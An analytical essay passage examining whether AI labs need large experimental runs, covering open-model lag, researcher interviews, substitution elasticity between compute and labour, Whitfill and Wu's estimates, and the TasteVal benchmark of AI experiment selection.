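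These moves fit the claim that some know-how comes only from doing large runs, since companies would have less reason to compete for experienced staff if they could learn everything from papers. But someone who has learned to recognise a failing run can teach the rest of a team, and a company with enough money can hire such a person. The need for this know-how therefore slows down a poorly funded university much more than it slows down a new company with billions of dollars.

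### Why open models can follow so closely

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. If frontier know-how were both essential and hard to get, one might expect a gap of years. The short lag is evidence that followers can train good models, but much weaker evidence that they could have found the methods on their own.

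A follower starts with choices that a leader has already proved at scale. Suppose a leader tests 40 changes at large scale and keeps the 20 that work. A follower that learns which 20 worked can skip all 40 tests and avoid the risk of a failed final run. Even a follower that learns only that the new model is much better at mathematics knows what kind of improvement to look for. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the method, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek had to work out the training recipe, including how large a model it needed, but it knew that such a model was possible.

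Copying the latest release can't explain the whole pattern. If a pretraining run takes three months, a four-month lag leaves only one month to study the leader's model, design a recipe and test it. Followers must therefore already be working on similar ideas when the leader's model comes out, or catching up through post-training, which can take only weeks. They can also train on answers from the leader's model.

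The lag may also understate the gap between laboratories, because it is based on tests of released models, and a closed laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If the leaders typically held models back three months longer than their followers did, a four-month lag between releases would mean a seven-month lag between laboratories. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are in ordinary use.

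A short lag can also correspond to a modest difference in computing power. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of only about 1.7 in four months. The four-month estimate doesn't show whether followers lack know-how, chips, or neither, because any of these could produce a gap of that size. A follower with as many chips as the leader would be a better test, especially if it tried a method the leader hadn't already used.

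### Running a job and choosing what goes into it

The evidence that know-how spreads is strongest for running large training jobs. Staff can learn how to restart a run, spot a faulty machine or load software on 50,000 processes from a logbook, a course or a colleague. Much of this knowledge ends up in shared software. The knowledge is incomplete because the largest jobs keep producing new faults, but a team can often solve those through persistence and careful reading, as OpenAI did with the summation bug.

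Choosing what to put into a large training run depends on knowing which results from small runs will hold up at scale, and the GPT-4.5 team found this difficult even after GPT-4. One of their biggest surprises was how differently the parts of their recipe scaled, although they had studied scaling for a year and made several large de-risking runs. They said that they keep revising their method for fitting scaling laws and use it to guide later models. Each large run lets them compare their predictions with the results.

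They also learned that the comparison depends on the test text. Laboratories usually measure loss on text kept out of training. If that text closely resembles something in the training data, a change that only helps the model memorise will look like an improvement. The best held-out text OpenAI had found was its own internal code, which it knew had never been on the internet. Outsiders can use private text of their own, but they can't check their results against OpenAI's.

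Joseph thought good choices had become harder to find. When he started training models on code at OpenAI, it felt shockingly easy because few people had tried it. By 2024, researchers had used up most of the easy improvements, and laboratories were putting far more people and compute into finding new ones.

A published recipe contains the changes that the developer kept, and usually includes little about those that failed at scale. A developer following the recipe needs that information once it tries something new, because it has to decide which of its own small-scale results to trust and has fewer large runs to check them against. Hiring researchers from other developers helps, because they remember which kinds of ideas tended to disappoint. The new employer still has to collect its own measurements, since the old one keeps the data.

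## Could better choice of experiments replace large runs?

A developer that could predict which results from small experiments would hold up at scale would need fewer large runs to check them. Staff learn some of this from earlier frontier runs. They might also learn it by planning and interpreting experiments more carefully, or by having AI systems do that work. The question matters most to people forecasting what will happen when AI systems do the research.

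### Five guesses at the gain

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked their five current or former laboratory researchers this question. They told each one to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each colleague, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

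Each researcher first estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, then guessed how soon the company would make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. Finally, the interviewers listed ways around a shortage of compute, such as having the copies work out when an experiment could be smaller and extrapolate from the result. The table gives the speed-ups the researchers expected for the experimental part of a project. Its last column divides the 3, 10 or 30 years by the number of years the researchers expected that progress to take.

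| Researcher | Smaller experiments wherever possible | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 30% faster | 15% faster | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | more than fixing all bugs | 1.5 to 2 times | less than fixing all bugs | about 3.3 times |
| 3 | 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 20 times |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
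| 5 | 15% to 20% faster | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 3 to 10 times |

Researchers' guesses about how much time smaller experiments would save imply very different things about current practice. If shrinking experiments would make them finish ten times sooner, about nine-tenths of today's experimental time is spent because runs are larger than necessary. If it would save only 5% of the time, laboratories already run almost everything at the smallest useful size. The researchers may have been thinking of different kinds of work, since a size that is wasteful in one area can be necessary in another, but the published answers don't include what each of them worked on.

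The individual gains, multiplied together, also don't match the overall estimates. Researcher 5 expected four small gains (the three in the table and 5% from better allocation of people and chips), which multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. Researcher 3's four gains multiply to between 400 and 20,000, but the overall estimate was 20. Part of the reason is that faster experiments speed up only part of a project. If experiments take half of a project's time, running them ten times as fast makes the project only 1.8 times as fast.

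Interviewees gave reasons on both sides. One said that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value, so someone better at choosing might run more of those. A third said that experiments were already queued for chips, and that extra thinking wouldn't shorten the queue much.

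Researchers also told Forethought that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Coding has since become less of an obstacle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If coding was the main limit in 2024, a laboratory today is more likely to run short of chips or of good ideas about what to test.

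Forethought found its interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviewees were guessing on the spot about a situation nobody has experienced. One objected that AI systems are very unlikely to match people in every skill while differing only in speed. Five such guesses, ranging from 5% to tenfold, can't give a useful average, but they do show that people who had worked at leading companies disagreed about how much of their own experimental compute was necessary.

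### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a larger group in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and spoke to 25, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier companies and most of the others were academics. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the 25 interviews, and data in 5. Some participants saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

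The interviewers asked about the path to automated research, its risks and how to govern it, but not about how large experiments have to be. Someone who named compute may have meant chips for large experiments, for final runs, or for running the AI researchers themselves. Ten interviews also included the point that serving customers takes chips away from research.

Fifteen participants in the study distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can easily produce ideas. A doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre, a few have a large effect, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few.

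If validation is the obstacle, and validating an idea means running it at scale, more ideas would lengthen the queue for chips. AI systems would reduce the need for large runs only if they could reject bad ideas without running them, or after much smaller runs. Field and colleagues didn't sample at random, and the first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so the counts are approximate.

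### How far can thinking stand in for chips?

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a lack of chips by adding researchers. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips eventually stops helping. In the simplest version of the standard formula, with chips and labour equally important, unlimited labour and fixed chips can raise the pace of research at most to:

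maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)), for σ below 1

An elasticity of 0.5 would limit research to 2 times today's pace, and 0.83 would limit it to about 30 times. A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital. That value would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace, no matter how many AI researchers a company had.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the factory figure is too low for AI research, because factories have no real equivalent of running an experiment at a smaller scale, stopping it early or designing it better. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the forecasts extend them over many factors of ten. Davidson finds a maximum pace below 10 times today's implausible,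 and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. These figures are informed opinion, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

In a thought experiment that AI forecasters debated online in 2025, three imaginary companies have the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of labour and time.

| Company | Researchers | Working time | H100 chips |
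|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800, of median quality | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 4,000 | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 200,000, all as good as the world's best 100 | 50 years | 200,000 |

The slow company barely has time to look at one set of results before planning the next experiments. The proposer of this comparison guessed that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress. He argued that the automated company should gain at least as much over the normal one, because although it has fewer chips at any moment, its staff can think for decades about which runs to use them for. His best guess was a gain of about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why losing labour would slow research greatly but adding it would speed research up only a little.

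One critic replied that the slow company would have 625,000 chips per researcher, while laboratories have built their working practices around today's ratio. A company that had always had so many chips and so few people would have automated its searches for good settings and learned to run everything in parallel. The fair comparison is with that company, and nobody knows how well it would do. The objection weakens the argument from symmetry, because some of the slow company's trouble comes from the sudden change rather than a lack of thinking.

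The comparison also assumes that the automated company's careful small runs would be informative. If a method's value appears only at a certain size, smaller runs won't reveal it even after fifty years of planning, though planning might keep the company from wasting its larger runs.

### Do useful experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Davidson's strongest point against a compute limit is that research needs experiments, not compute as such. When training methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. It can then run more AI researchers and more experiments without new hardware.

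His note also sets out the sceptical reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, such as runs that use 1% of the laboratory's compute. On this view, better methods don't allow more of these experiments, because the laboratory uses the efficiency gain to make its final model more capable and has to test ideas for that model in proportionately large runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the size of the runs they need is fixed or grows with the frontier. The table shows how much this matters, using invented figures for a laboratory whose research compute starts at 11 times that of its final run. Each year, research compute triples and the final run grows fivefold.

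| Year | Research compute | Final run | Experiments at 1% of that year's final run | Experiments at the size used in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 33 | 5 | 660 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 99 | 25 | 396 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 297 | 125 | 238 | 29,700 |

After three years, the laboratory can do about a fifth as many experiments as at the start if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the final run, but 27 times as many if experiments of the original size remain useful.

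Davidson answered the sceptics that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. He also argued that algorithmic progress would have slowed if near-frontier experiments had been the limit, and it hasn't. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can do far fewer of those experiments than before.

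A reader of the note replied that the history looks different inside a single company. A laboratory that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size, as long as its total budget has grown too. Each leading company would then have as many near-frontier experiments as before, even though the world as a whole would have fewer. Davidson answered, without much confidence, that the companies' largest runs have grown faster than their stocks of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. That leaves room for many large experiments, but a single year can't show whether the number of such experiments was rising or falling.

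Better extrapolation could also explain how laboratories kept up their pace with fewer near-frontier runs. Scaling laws and better ways of transferring settings may have made each small run more informative. If so, skill has already replaced some large runs, and the open question is how many more it can replace.

Another participant in the online debate suggested that a company could stop raising the size of its final run. If it made progress 100 times as fast by optimising for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as for one of 10²⁷, the smaller target might be the better choice. The company would give up some of the gains from the extra compute, and it couldn't use any ability that appears only in larger models. Davidson doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because such models might have been too weak to learn these skills.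 The same problem applies to the advances that Josephson thinks show their value only at scale.

The Transformer and mixture of experts were found on small models ten years ago and are still in use, which counts against the strict sceptical view that experiments are informative only near the current frontier. The milder version, that researchers need ever larger runs to find each further improvement, fits both that fact and the growth in experimental compute that Barnett found.

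### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had done. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Companies choose their mix of staff and chips partly by price, so how the mix changes with prices shows how easily one replaces the other.

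The price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' pay over this period, and companies bought far more compute per employee. When Whitfill and Wu treated research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. If this estimate is right, chips and researchers are good substitutes, and a company with many AI researchers could make fast progress on a fixed number of chips.

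They then assumed that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The cost of each one rises with the size of the frontier run, and it grew faster than researchers' pay. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments produces no extra progress.

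| Data or method | σ if raw compute matters | σ if near-frontier experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But with the different compute prices, the estimate for raw compute falls below 1, which would make chips and researchers mild complements. It is only about one standard error below 1, so the data can't show whether the true value is above or below 1. The estimates in the other column stay near or below zero in every check.

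The near-frontier estimate has a more serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no data on research compute by company and year, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, but Davidson and his critics disagree about that number. It also puts the same training figure on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain the close fit (an R² of 0.98).

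The ratio may also be very inaccurate. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates for published models, which cover only final runs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs, rather than a third as much. A constant error would barely affect the estimate, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

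In Whitfill and Wu's model, better choice of experiments would have to raise x, a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If researchers can predict a frontier result accurately from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000, and the same compute provides a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume x is constant, in which case its value doesn't affect their result. If AI systems could keep raising x, the limit on near-frontier experiments would loosen without new chips.

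Other researchers treat the matter as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, citing Whitfill and Wu. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion of AI progress if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. Their companies have better data on this than anyone else, so either the internal evidence is also inconclusive or they couldn't publish it.

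### How well do AI systems choose experiments?

Until recently, nobody had measured this directly. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing tests mostly covered software engineering, not the choice of research ideas. They cited 2025 work by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

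Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to separate choosing experiments from coding them. The person or AI system under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is the Coder for every Researcher and runs each experiment on one H100 GPU. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models and fine-tuning finished ones. Each attempt may use up to 40 GPU-hours.

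For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before the tasks, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt on each was the baseline for the compute multiplier, the ratio of the expert's compute to the system's at the same score.

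The best system, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best systems has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months. The systems have become much quicker at reaching an expert's score than at exceeding it.

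Extra thinking may also have replaced some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for results, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. The gain could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. The system often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for stopping a run early.

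Predicting a result accurately is the most direct way to avoid running an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI systems to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, given a description of each experiment and the scores of those before it. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, while random variation between identical runs sets a minimum of about 0.21. The best systems have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and would close 90% of it by about October 2030 if the trend continues.

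The systems had weaknesses that would matter more in a large laboratory. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Laboratories also rarely have a perfect score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, two systems' multipliers fell by roughly half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

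None of the 540 AI submissions to TasteVal that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The benchmark therefore measures how well systems tune, combine and adapt known methods. If the next large advance resembles the Transformer, TasteVal results would be little help in predicting who would find it.

Its runs are also tiny. Forty hours on an H100 at full speed comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-2 and less than a three-millionth of that used to train Grok 4. A submission's score comes from the small model or dataset that the Researcher produced, and nobody trains a larger model to test whether the same choices would still be best. A system could have a high multiplier on these tasks and still be poor at judging which results will hold at larger scale. Jaffe and Sherburn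 say the small scale is one reason their results may overstate the systems' skill at frontier research. They also note that their budget covers one experiment at a time, while frontier laboratories run many at once.

When they put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the model's estimated probability that better choice of experiments alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the multiplier grows as fast in frontier research as on a single chip.

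AI systems that run whole projects do worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers and judged none up to the standard of a leading conference. The experiments were the main weakness, often covering one small dataset and one model, too little to show how results change with size. Zhang and colleagues repeated the chip-intensive projects on a more powerful chip and ruled out compute as the cause. The agents used models older than the best ones in TasteVal, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better.

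### Which runs could a better chooser skip?

A multiplier like TasteVal's would help a laboratory less than it appears to if it applied only to small runs. In the invented laboratory described earlier, the 5,000 tiny experiments, the 100 medium ones and the five runs at a tenth of full size each use, as a group, half as much compute as the final run. A multiplier of 2.3 on the tiny and medium experiments would cut the total for experiments from 1.5 final runs to about 0.94, so the same compute budget would support 1.6 times as much experimental work. Even if perfect choices made the tiny and medium experiments unnecessary, the gain would be only threefold, because the laboratory would still need the five large runs.

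To save more compute, the laboratory has to skip some of the large runs, and whether it should depends on the faults they would have caught. A test at a tenth of full size uses 10% of the final run's compute. If the fault it looks for would waste a quarter of the final run, the test is worth running when the chance of finding it is above 40%, since 40% of a quarter is 10%. If the fault would ruin the whole run, the threshold falls to 10%. A person or AI system that predicts scaling well enough to bring the chance below those levels can replace the test. TasteVal's tasks don't measure this skill, and the staff who trained GPT-4.5 still found it difficult after a year of preparation.
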